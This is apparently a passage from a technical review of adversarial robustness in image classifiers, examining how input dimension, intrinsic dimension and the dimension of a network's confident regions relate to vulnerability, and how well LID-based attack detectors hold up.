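"First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" tested whether the gradient sum still grows in proportion to √d after training, where d is the input dimension. It trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters on CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 pixels per side and on versions enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. From 32 to 256 pixels, d grows 64-fold, so the gradient sum should grow eightfold. After training, it still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same.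 The attacks were very weak, with an L∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255.

The trend weakened as adversarial training got stronger, and it disappeared at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. For a given clean accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they first shrank the images back to 32 pixels. This fits the unused-weight explanation. Pixels within a copied block never differ in clean data, so standard training doesn't penalize a network's sensitivity to such differences, but adversarial training does.

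Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with images whose extra pixels held real detail instead of copies of existing pixels. They took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes and shrank them from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability again rose with resolution, but adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones, even though the originals have higher dimension. Haldar and colleagues' warning about needlessly high resolution may therefore apply only where the extra pixels add nothing useful, or where training is not adversarial.

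During training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap between them grew in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training points, networks may return to something like their initial gradients. If so, d determines how steep the network is where training has had little effect, and coverage determines how many inputs lie in those regions.

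### Crowded neighbours

*High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) finds that higher intrinsic dimension makes attacks easier. The paper studies retrieval, in which a system ranks stored items by their distance from a query.

The growth law behind the dimension estimators shows why k matters. If the local intrinsic dimension around the query is ℓ, the number of items within distance t grows as t^ℓ. The nearest item then lies at about (1/100)^(1/ℓ) of the distance to the hundredth. To bring the hundredth item to first place, an attacker must move it towards the query by a share

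1 − (1/100)^(1/ℓ)

of its distance. This share is 90% for ℓ = 2, 30% for ℓ = 13, 15% for ℓ = 28 and less than 5% for ℓ = 100. As *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (2020) shows, the necessary share also varies less from case to case as ℓ rises.

The nearest right-class and wrong-class training images tend to be almost equally far away in high intrinsic dimensions. The robustness guarantee for a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on the gap between these two distances, so it similarly shrinks relative to them.

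This argument does not depend on the ambient dimension d. It predicts that, at fixed d, raising the manifold dimension k makes attacks easier, even though the codimension falls. Coverage predicts the same effect but through a different mechanism, since the calculation here depends on the ratio of two distances and not on the number of samples.

The result also describes the perturbation relative to the distances between points, which usually increase with dimension. In a cube with sides of fixed length, these distances grow as √ℓ, so the absolute perturbation shrinks only as 1/√ℓ. The theorem is about rankings by distance, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural network, which doesn't have to treat nearby pictures alike.

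### Natural and medical images

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski compared four natural image datasets with seven datasets of X-rays and other medical scans. They resized all the images to 224 × 224 pixels, reduced every task to two classes and used training sets of 500 to 1,750 images. These choices remove several of the usual differences between datasets.

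Their main predictor of vulnerability was label sharpness, which measures how alike two images can be while having different labels. With labels y of 0 or 1, they estimated it from 1,000 images as

K = maximum of |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The numerator is 1 for images of different classes and 0 otherwise, so K is one divided by the smallest distance between classes in the sample. In the notation of Theorem 3, K is 1/(2r), with r estimated from the sample. K was typically about 2.5 times as high for medical images, where a small tumour can change the label.

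They attacked six networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method and measured how much the average loss increased. The table shows the correlation between this increase and label sharpness across the datasets.

| Network | ε = 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
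| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

All 24 correlations are positive, but only eight exceed about 0.60, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with eleven datasets. Medical datasets were both sharper and more vulnerable, so the correlations may partly reflect some other difference between scans and photographs. As a further check, Konz and Mazurowski added a set of skin photographs whose sharpness was near the top of the range for natural images. Some networks trained on it were about as vulnerable as those trained on natural images, and others fell between the natural and medical groups.

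The measure of damage is another weakness. A one-step attack is weak, and the rise in loss depends partly on the size of the network's output scores.

Konz and Mazurowski also derive a lower bound on robustness proportional to 1/K. They show that, with enough data, a network's output changes no faster than the true labels between points on the manifold. But the bound requires the network to be equally smooth off the manifold, where the unused weights of a standard network can make it much steeper. The derivation therefore excludes by assumption the problem that codimension is supposed to cause.

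The study gives some support to class separation as a predictor but does not settle the role of k. Clean test error rose with k within both groups of datasets. Neither k nor d appears in the limit on robustness, and the correlations in the table involve only sharpness.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding and colleagues changed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 while leaving the content recognisable. Their saturation operation pushes each value x towards 0 or 1:

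x′ = 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2

At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and as p grows it approaches pure black and white in each colour channel. For any finite p, the operation is continuous and reversible, so d, k and the codimension stay the same.

They trained and tested a new network on each version, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. As p increased from 2 to 16, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At p = 1, which makes images greyer, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Standard networks classified the clean images almost equally well up to p = 16. On MNIST, smoothing the digits lowered robust accuracy, again with little effect on standard accuracy.

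A gain of 36 percentage points at constant codimension shows that factors other than codimension can matter a great deal. Saturation moves images apart, so greater separation between classes could explain the gain, and Ding and colleagues found that separation correlated with robust accuracy. To test whether separation alone was enough, they scaled different versions of MNIST to have the same average distance between classes. At a distance of 7.12, robustness was 91.3% for smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for black-and-white ones, so separation explains only part of the effect. They also tested whether saturated images were safer only because the legal pixel range left less room for changes. Letting attacks leave that range did not account for the difference.

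Adversarially trained MNIST networks learn threshold filters, which are a likely explanation for their robustness on black-and-white digits. How well these filters work depends on pixel values, not on the number of dimensions.

Ding and colleagues give a similar theoretical example about labels. The data are spread evenly through the cube, so the codimension is zero. If the label depends on whether one coordinate exceeds 1/2, an L∞ attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 8/255 succeeds on about 6% of points. If it depends on whether the average of all 3,072 coordinates exceeds 1/2, the attacker succeeds on at least 92%, because small changes to every coordinate add up. Both problems have the same d and k, and the classifier makes no mistakes on clean data in either.

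### Why standard datasets are a poor test

These results make it hard to interpret a comparison between two ordinary datasets. With adversarial training, Ding and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the L∞ budget for MNIST was almost ten times as large. CIFAR-10 has the higher ambient dimension and codimension, and probably the higher intrinsic dimension. Its pixel values are also less extreme and its pictures more varied, so almost any explanation of adversarial examples would predict lower robustness on CIFAR-10.

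Changing the budgets would not solve the problem. The same L∞ budget can be trivial for black-and-white digits and large for low-contrast photographs. The same L2 budget means a smaller change per pixel at higher resolution. ImageNet also has a thousand classes, which gives an attacker many more wrong labels to aim for.

A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to classify robustly. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that kept only the edges of the clothes; both have 784 coordinates. Standard networks were less accurate on the edges, at 88.3% against 92.7% on the full images. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was 86.6% on the edges and 65.3% on the full images.

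Controlled tests are still scarce. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) points out that researchers have rarely checked the assumptions behind explanations based on high dimensionality against data.

A better test of k could use an image generator such as BigGAN. Freezing some of its inputs, as Pope and colleagues did to test dimension estimators, limits k without changing d. Researchers would still have to match class separation and image contrast, since Haldar and colleagues' simulation and Ding and colleagues' saturated photographs show that either could distort the result.

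## Does the dimension of the region a network assigns to a class predict its robustness?

The properties of a dataset cannot explain why one network trained on it is more robust than another, so a measure that ranks networks by robustness has to depend on the network. All CIFAR-10 networks are tested on the same photographs, with the same codimension and the same distances between classes, yet robust accuracies on RobustBench range from 0% to 73.71%. Extra training images explain only part of this range, since Mądry and colleagues' network reached 44% without them.

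One possible predictor of robustness is the dimension of a network's confident region for a class, meaning all the inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above some threshold. Two papers, both co-authored by Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, have measured this dimension and reach opposite conclusions about whether a high dimension goes with more robustness or less.

Strictly speaking, a confident region has the same dimension in every network, robust or not. Probabilities change continuously with the input, so if the class probability exceeds the threshold at one image, it also does at every image in some small ball around it. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. A measure that gives different networks different values must reflect something else, such as the region's width at a coarse scale or the spread of a particular sample from it.

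### Random slices

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut the input space with random flat slices. In a three-dimensional room, a line and a plane almost always meet, while two lines almost never do. In general, a flat target and a random flat slice meet if their dimensions add up to at least d, the dimension of the space. The dimension of the smallest slice that reliably meets the target therefore equals the target's codimension.

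For a trained network and a target class, the procedure is:

1. Pick a training image from another class and m random perpendicular directions. The slice contains every input that differs from the image only along those directions.
2. Search the slice by gradient descent for an input with a high probability of the target class.
3. Repeat this ten times for each of many values of m, with new images and directions.
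4. Fit a curve to the probabilities reached and find the m at which it crosses 50%. This is the critical slice dimension m*, and the region's effective dimension is d − m*.

For a small ResNet with over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for all ten classes, so changing a photograph along fewer than 72 random directions was enough to make the network assign it to another class. Retraining the network from a different random start gave similar values.

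A confident region is not flat, so Fort and colleagues justify the method with Gordon's escape theorem, which works with angular size instead of dimension. Project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image and call the result S. Its Gaussian width is

w(S) = average over g of [ maximum over x in S of g·x ]

where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and x is measured from the starting image. The theorem proves that a random m-dimensional slice through the image will probably miss the region if w(S) is well below √(d − m). If slices of that size hit reliably, w(S)² must be at least roughly d − m, and Fort and colleagues take w(S)² as the effective dimension. For a flat n-dimensional piece, it comes to n.

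For other shapes, the effective dimension can differ greatly from the ordinary dimension. A solid ball of radius R whose centre is at distance L from the image has an ordinary dimension of d but an effective dimension of about d(R/L)². In CIFAR-10's space, where d is 3,072, the ball's effective dimension is about 768 if R is half of L, and it reaches 3,000 only if R is nearly 99% of L.

Effective dimension is also a poor measure of how much an attacker has to change an image. If pixel values are unrestricted, a random line through any image crosses the decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier. So m* is 1 however far away the boundary is, even though a more distant boundary requires a larger perturbation. Fort and colleagues' search doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the point it finds may be far from the starting photograph.

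### Larger regions in better networks

Fort and colleagues found that most changes that improved a network also raised the effective dimension of its regions. The dimension rose as the training set grew from 250 images to 50,000, and again with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. It was also higher in wider networks. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels can memorise their training images but cannot generalise, and their regions had a lower effective dimension.

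The robustness comparison used WideResNets of eleven widths, with 15 random starts per width. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy when every pixel received Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They also did better on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption. The comparison does not hold width fixed, and wider networks had both higher-dimensional regions and better test accuracy, so width could account for much of this.

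None of these tests used an adversarial attack. Fort and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because earlier work had found it a useful predictor of adversarial robustness. But noise of that strength has an L2 length of about 2.8, more than five times the usual attack budget, and networks can withstand it while failing under much shorter perturbations chosen by an attacker. RobustBench's standard entry uses one of the eleven designs, WideResNet-28-10, and has a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. The others had no adversarial training either and would probably score about the same, so the correlation ranks networks whose robust accuracies would hardly differ.

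Ensembles were an exception to this pattern, because averaging the probabilities of several independently trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension of the regions. For small ensembles, codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues explain this by treating the ensemble's region as the intersection of its members' regions. If three regions each have a codimension of 50 and their orientations are unrelated, their intersection has a codimension of about 150.

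### Climbing out of noise

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) samples the confident region directly. Each sample starts as noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent, with values clipped to that range at each step, then raises the probability of the target class until it passes 90%. From up to a million samples per class, Salvatore and colleagues compute the participation ratio (a count of the directions that hold most of the variance) and the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension.

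| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region, standard network | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
| Confident region, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The TwoNN values for confident regions are lower bounds, since they were still rising at a million samples.

Across 18 networks from RobustBench, both measures tended to fall as robust accuracy rose. The paper shows this in plots and gives no correlation coefficient. The relationship is weaker for single classes. In one network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, the participation ratio was 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, about the same as in a standard network with a robust accuracy of zero.

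Nearly all the sampled images look like noise to a person, except for some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, some samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot be robust until its regions are about as low-dimensional as the set of images people would put in the same class.

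They repeated the measurement on nine ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, using only the participation ratio and a threshold of 80%. The ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. It was again lower for more robust networks.

CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, gave similar results. Its confident region for a caption was the set of all images that scored at least 0.6. With CIFAR-sized inputs, the participation ratio was 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck". At full resolution, it was over 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and it was no different for a string of random letters.

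The threshold of 0.6 makes the CLIP comparison hard to interpret. Natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25. The region above the threshold therefore excludes nearly all ordinary photographs of bedrooms. It contains images optimised to score far above the natural range, so its dimension is weak evidence of which images CLIP would ordinarily match to the caption.

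### Does high dimension bring a region close?

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with robustness by distance. A high-dimensional region fills more of the input space, they argue, so every image lies close to it and an attacker has only a short way to go. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the region is a solid k-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random point of the cube is approximately

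(d − k)/6 + [ max(0, √(k/6) − R) ]²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in directions the ellipsoid lacks. The second is the distance left over within its own directions when the point lies beyond its edge.

With radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 at the full 3,072 dimensions. At full dimension, the formula gives 11. The mean square of the radii is 372, so R is 19.3, and the squared difference between that and √(3072/6), which is 22.6, is 11. The formula underestimates the distance because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52, so the reported value is about right and the formula's is too small by a factor of nearly five.

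Even the correct value, a squared distance of 50, is too large to explain adversarial examples. It corresponds to an L2 distance of 7.1, whereas Shamir and colleagues' unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10 needed an average distance of only 0.30.

The toy model also shows that distance depends on size as well as dimension. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, and an ellipsoid with 264 dimensions and large radii is equally far away. The full-dimensional ellipsoid is close because of both its size and its dimension.

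A high-dimensional region also need not fill most of the space. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so the ten regions do not overlap and can each occupy at most a tenth of the cube on average. Even a small region can be close to much of the cube. By Shafahi and colleagues' inequality for the cube, at least half of the cube's points lie within a distance of 1.9 of any region that fills a millionth of it.

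For real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared L2 distance between each starting noise image and the image where the search stopped. It was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. These values are upper bounds on the squared distance to the region, because gradient ascent may not find the nearest point.

The bound looks loose for the most robust networks. If the colour values in photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, as is typical of CIFAR-10, the squared distance between a photograph and a noise image is only about 450. So if such a network classifies even one ordinary photograph of a truck as a truck with a probability above 90%, its truck region is nearer to the noise than the search suggests.

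Because an attacker starts from a photograph instead of noise, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement for the truck class from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely followed them across the networks, which supports using noise as a stand-in for photographs. But the distance from a photograph to a wrong class's region is nearly the same as the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, so it grows with robust accuracy almost by definition. The explanation therefore depends on whether dimension adds anything beyond this distance.

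### How much of the measurement is the starting noise?

Every sample begins as uniform noise, which has almost the highest possible dimension by both measures. If the search ends after a short step, the samples are still mostly noise and should have about the same dimension as noise. Salvatore and colleagues don't report the noise's dimension by either measure, but it can be calculated.

The participation ratio of N independent noise images is about 1/(1/d + 1/N). TwoNN instead estimates dimension from the ratio of the distances to an image's second-nearest and nearest neighbors. The squared distances from one noise image to the others are nearly normally distributed, with a mean of d/6 and a standard deviation of √(d/30). In CIFAR-10's space, the nearest of a million noise images is at a squared distance of about 464, and the second nearest is typically at about 466. Ratios this close to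 1 give an estimate of about 450.

| | Participation ratio, reported | Noise (calculated) | TwoNN, reported | Noise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | about 3,000 | 3,063 | at least 500 | about 450 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-sized inputs | about 2,650 | 3,063 | 412 to 420 or more | about 450 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 | 130,800 | – | – |
| CLIP, full resolution | over 135,000 | 130,800 | at least 3,450 | about 3,400 |

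The calculated values assume a million samples. (Independent samples in that number would not be expected to score above 130,800 at full resolution, so the CLIP figure of 135,000 presumably involves more samples or an extrapolation.)

The agreement is close enough that the results for standard networks and for CLIP may reflect little more than the starting noise. Other measurements in the paper fit this reading. The variances of the standard network's samples along different directions cluster tightly around 0.1, close to the 1/12 (0.083) that uniform noise has in every direction. The samples' power spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the flat spectrum to the region itself, but leftover starting noise would produce it too. Leftover noise would also explain why CLIP's regions scored the same for a bedroom as for random letters.

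Step length alone can greatly change the participation ratio. Suppose the search adds variation in only ten directions, independent of the noise. If that variation has an average squared length of 5, the noise dominates and the participation ratio of the samples is still about 2,760. If the average squared length is 300 in the same ten directions, the ratio drops to about 34. The search has to travel farther to fool a more robust network, so that network's participation ratio can be lower even if its regions are otherwise the same.

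The choice of starting images matters as much. Images of a single colour vary in only three ways, the amounts of red, green and blue, so a random set of them has a participation ratio of about 3. If a standard network's regions are as close to these images as they are to noise, a short step into a region would leave that ratio nearly unchanged. The participation ratio measured for the same region would then be 3 or 3,000, depending on the starting images.

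The comparison with people has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues compare a network's region, which includes every input it labels confidently, with a collection of natural photographs, but people also recognise images that are not natural photographs. For example, anyone would recognise a cat in a million copies of one clear cat picture, each with its own faint noise, and these copies have a participation ratio of 3,063. The set of images that people call "cat" therefore also has nearly full dimension by this measure.

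### What the lower values may show

The fall to about 250 in the most robust networks is harder to attribute to the starting noise, because a long search need not lower the participation ratio. The ratio would stay high if each sample moved in its own random direction. It would also stay high if every sample moved by the same amount in the same direction, because a shared shift adds no variance. In a linear classifier, for example, the search projects each noise image onto a flat boundary, and the participation ratio stays near 3,071 whether the boundary is close or far, as long as few pixels reach the edge of their range.

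The ratio falls only if the samples differ mainly along a limited number of shared directions, so the low values suggest that robust networks' gradients lead to a fairly small set of patterns. The recognisable deer and horses also suggest this, as does the power spectrum, which is steeper for robust networks and somewhat closer to that of photographs.

The patterns still mostly differ from those of natural images. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in photographs of the same class. The overlap was no greater than chance for standard networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones. A lower participation ratio therefore does not show that a region has taken on the shape of the natural data.

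Differences in the search may also account for part of the trend. When plain gradient ascent failed, Salvatore and colleagues added momentum or noise or switched to another optimiser, mostly for the more robust networks. In two cases, including one class of the most robust network, the search never succeeded. They also left out networks whose gradients are of little use to an attacker. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the sampling method varied with robustness, which the dimension was supposed to predict.

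### Two papers with opposite signs

| | Fort and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in the robustness test | WideResNets without adversarial training | RobustBench networks, mostly adversarially trained |
| Robustness | Gaussian noise and common corruptions | AutoAttack, L∞ budget 8/255 |
| Dimension | number of random directions needed to reach the region | spread of samples found from noise |
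| Confidence threshold | 50% | 90% |
| More robust networks have | higher-dimensional regions | lower-dimensional regions |

The results are compatible because the two tests differ in almost every respect. Among networks with standard training, those with slightly larger regions may generalise better and tolerate more random noise. Adversarial training may then shrink the regions by much more than they vary among those networks. The 2022 trend is not universal, since ensembles had lower-dimensional regions but better accuracy.

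Salvatore and colleagues do not discuss the conflict or cite the 2022 paper by Fort and colleagues. They say that earlier work had examined decision boundaries only near the data and had never looked at their global dimension, but Fort and colleagues had measured it.

Two of the 2022 findings fit poorly with the newer account. Networks trained on shuffled labels had regions of lower effective dimension but learned nothing that applies to new images, so a low dimension alone doesn't show that a network agrees with people. More training images raised the effective dimension, while Salvatore and colleagues suggest that extra images from diffusion models help by bringing a network's regions closer to the real data. Both findings were measured using slices, in networks with standard training, and the participation ratio of adversarially trained networks might behave differently.

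The papers also disagree about the participation ratio of natural images. Fort and colleagues report 260 ± 30 for single CIFAR-10 classes, while the later paper reports about 10. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images on this measure. But they also report in the same appendix that 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance. With the usual formula, that limits the participation ratio to about 98/0.9², or 121, even if the variance is spread evenly over those directions. A ratio of about 10 is consistent with this limit.

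### What would settle the question

Measuring both kinds of dimension on the same networks would show whether the two papers' results conflict because the networks differ or because the measures do. The set should include standard networks of several widths, adversarially trained networks and ensembles, all attacked with AutoAttack. If slice dimension fell with robust accuracy, the two papers' results would be different parts of one trend. If it rose while the participation ratio fell, "dimension" would refer to two unrelated quantities.

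To remove the effect of the starting noise, one could compute the participation ratio of the displacements (each final image minus its starting image) and repeat the search from photographs and plain colours. For a linear classifier, the displacements all lie along one direction, so their variation has at most one dimension, compared with about 3,071 for the final images. One could then test the theory by checking whether this corrected dimension still predicts robust accuracy among networks for which the search travels equally far. One cannot tell from the published plots, because distance, dimension and robust accuracy all change together in them.

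Comparing classes within one network is another test that needs no new training. If attackers exploit high-dimensional regions, attacked images should most often be misclassified as the classes whose regions have the highest dimension. The network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% should then misclassify attacked images as frogs far more often than as dogs.

None of these comparisons would show that low dimension causes robustness. Salvatore and colleagues argue that training should aim to reduce the dimension of confident regions, but no network in their study was trained to do that. A direct experiment would train a network on clean images only, with a penalty on the dimension of its confident regions, and then measure its robust accuracy with AutoAttack. If the dimension fell and robust accuracy stayed near zero, low dimension would be a by-product of adversarial training rather than the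 reason it works.

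## Can these measures judge a classifier in use?

The operator of an image classifier may want to know how easily someone could fool it, or whether a given input is an attack. Codimension cannot help the operator choose between two classifiers, because it depends on the images, and both classifiers receive the same ones. Coverage and the dimension of confident regions differ between classifiers, but they are hard to measure outside a laboratory.

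### Obstacles to measuring a deployed system

Measuring coverage requires the training set, and many operators use a network that another organisation trained on unreleased data. They could instead measure how far a new picture is from their own collection, but a picture close to that collection may still be unlike anything in the training set.

Resizing makes the ambient dimension ambiguous. A 12-megapixel colour photograph has 36 million coordinates, but a network that takes 224 × 224 pixels receives only 150,528. If the resizing step averages neighbouring pixels, changes along most of the photograph's normal directions cancel out before they reach the network. The codimension of the original photograph is therefore much larger than the number of directions an attacker can use. Measurements of the network, such as the participation ratio of CLIP's confident regions, also depend on input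 size.

Live inputs also drift, for example when the operator installs a new camera. Noise raises neighbour-based estimates of dimension, so a noisier camera could look like an attack. Drift can also make inputs easier to attack without triggering an alarm, as happened with the grey-background MNIST digits, whose feature distances barely changed.

The method in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* needs the network's gradients to measure a confident region, and most outside users don't have access to them. An operator who does could instead run AutoAttack on a few thousand test images and measure robust accuracy directly.

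### Flagging inputs by local intrinsic dimension

Researchers have also used dimension to flag individual inputs as suspicious. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built a detector from local intrinsic dimension (LID). For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 clean training images at random.
2. Pass these and the new image through the network, and record the values at every layer.
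3. At each layer, find the 20 images of the batch that are closest to the new one, and estimate LID from their distances by maximum likelihood.
4. Feed the estimates, one per layer, to a logistic regression that labels the image as attacked or not.

Ma and colleagues trained the logistic regression on clean images, attacked images, and images with random noise as large as the attack. They labeled the noisy images as not attacked so that the detector would not react to every disturbance.

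They expected attacked images to have a higher LID because an attack can change every coordinate and so push the image off its manifold. The image's neighbours should then come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one alone.

AUC is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random unattacked one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector's AUC ranged from 82.4% for a one-step attack to 99.8% for an iterative one, and it was 98.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A detector trained only on the one-step attack reached 82% to 93% on four others. LID beat two older scores in every test, one based on the density of nearby data and one on the network's uncertainty.

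The detector seems to respond to how an attack distorts the network's features, which can happen even if the image barely changes. These results do not show that it measures distance from the manifold of photographs. Suppose an image's neighbours are about 8 away in L2 and its estimated dimension is 25. A perturbation of length 0.5, at right angles to the differences between the images, adds 0.25 to squared distances of about 64, which raises the estimate by only 0.4%, to 25.1. This fits Ma and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where the estimates began to separate attacked images only in the network's late, fully connected layers.

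A batch of 100 images is also too small to measure dimension accurately, because the 20 "nearest" images are a fifth of the batch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unstable at this size but argue that the logistic regression compensates.

### How the detector failed

Ma and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to keep LID low. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% of images when it used one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later found that attacks could defeat the detector without targeting it, and that the detector passed 97% of the altered images as clean. The earlier attack had failed because LID is hard to optimise, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector was secure. Ma and colleagues had presented the detector as a proof of concept,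 not a complete defence.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reported limitations of LID when attacks varied in how confidently the network gave the wrong answer. They also found LID ineffective when the adversarial examples came from a different network. The second result matters in practice because an outsider without access to the operator's network may well develop an attack on another one.

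An independent comparison, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), found that the detector often raised false alarms on every dataset except MNIST when trained on certain attacks, and that it was ineffective against very small perturbations. It also found that distance-based detectors do poorly on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of more varied photographs. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) offers theoretical bounds to justify using LID in detectors. But a link between perturbations and LID does not rule out an attacker finding perturbations that leave LID low.

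### GradID and other successors

One successor, multiLID, keeps each neighbour's contribution separate instead of combining them into one estimate. With ten neighbours and eight layers, it gives the classifier 80 numbers per image rather than eight. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses the same features to recognise artificially generated images.

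In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) measure the dimension of gradients instead of images. For each input, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. They add it to a reference set of gradients from clean images and estimate the dimension of the enlarged set. They flag the input as an attack if the estimate is below the 10th or above the 90th percentile for clean inputs. They expect attacked images to have gradients of lower dimension, the reverse of the pattern Ma and colleagues found in features.

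On CIFAR-10, GradID detected between 92.7% and 100% of attacked images, depending on the attack. On MS COCO, a set of photographs, it detected 85.4% to 95.3%. The percentile thresholds imply that GradID also flags about 20% of clean images, which these rates don't count.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm needs the correct label of each input, which an operator does not have. For the last layer, the gradient that belongs to class c is

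(p_c − t_c) × h

where p_c is the probability the network gives class c, t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h is the list of features that the last layer receives. If the network is confidently right, every p_c is close to t_c and the gradient is nearly zero. If an attack has made the network wrong, the gradient is large. The correct label therefore gives away the error, and an operator who had it could simply compare it with the network's answer. Using the network's own answer as the label would remove most of this signal, because a confident wrong answer then also gives a gradient near zero.

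The comparison with ten other detectors is also hard to check. Razmjoo and colleagues cite Shafahi and colleagues' theoretical paper as the source of the other detectors' figures, but that paper is older than nearly all of those detectors. They also acknowledge a "primary focus on non-adaptive attacks" and leave attackers who know about GradID to future work.

*GeoDetect* does include informed attackers. It applies LID and several simpler scores, such as the average distance to the ten nearest clean examples, to the features of vision-language models, which process images and text together. The table gives the AUC for attacks on images in a task that matches pictures with captions. Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs, and ALBEF and TCL are other vision-language models.

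| Model and dataset | Distance, ordinary attack | Distance, informed attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer), Flickr30k | 100% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| CLIP (transformer), COCO | 100% | 68.4% | 99.98% | 83.8% |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL, Flickr30k | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

The paper describes the detectors as robust, but several of the AUCs are close to chance, and one, 31.6%, is well below it. In some other tests, LID detected attacks more easily when they were designed to evade it. On ALBEF, for example, its AUC rose from 74.3% to 89.8% for an attack on the combined image and text features. Designing an attack to evade a detector should not make it easier to detect, so this one may have been poorly optimised, although the tests also used different batch sizes. The informed results are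 therefore best read as upper limits on the detectors' performance against a stronger attacker.

The results for ordinary attacks, which don't take the detector into account, also give little reason to prefer dimension to distance. Average distance did at least as well as LID in all four rows of the table.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. LID had an AUC of 91.8% on ALBEF and COCO under the ordinary attack, but catching 95% of attacked images meant flagging 35.9% of clean ones. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a million inputs would produce about 950 correct alarms and 359,000 false ones. An operator would have to check nearly 380 flagged inputs for each real attack found.

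A detector built for one classifier may not work with its replacement. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that a new network can change both the number and the distribution of the values the detector receives. The paper studies how to transfer detectors between networks, and its final evaluation uses attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

### Attack tests and Lipschitz estimates

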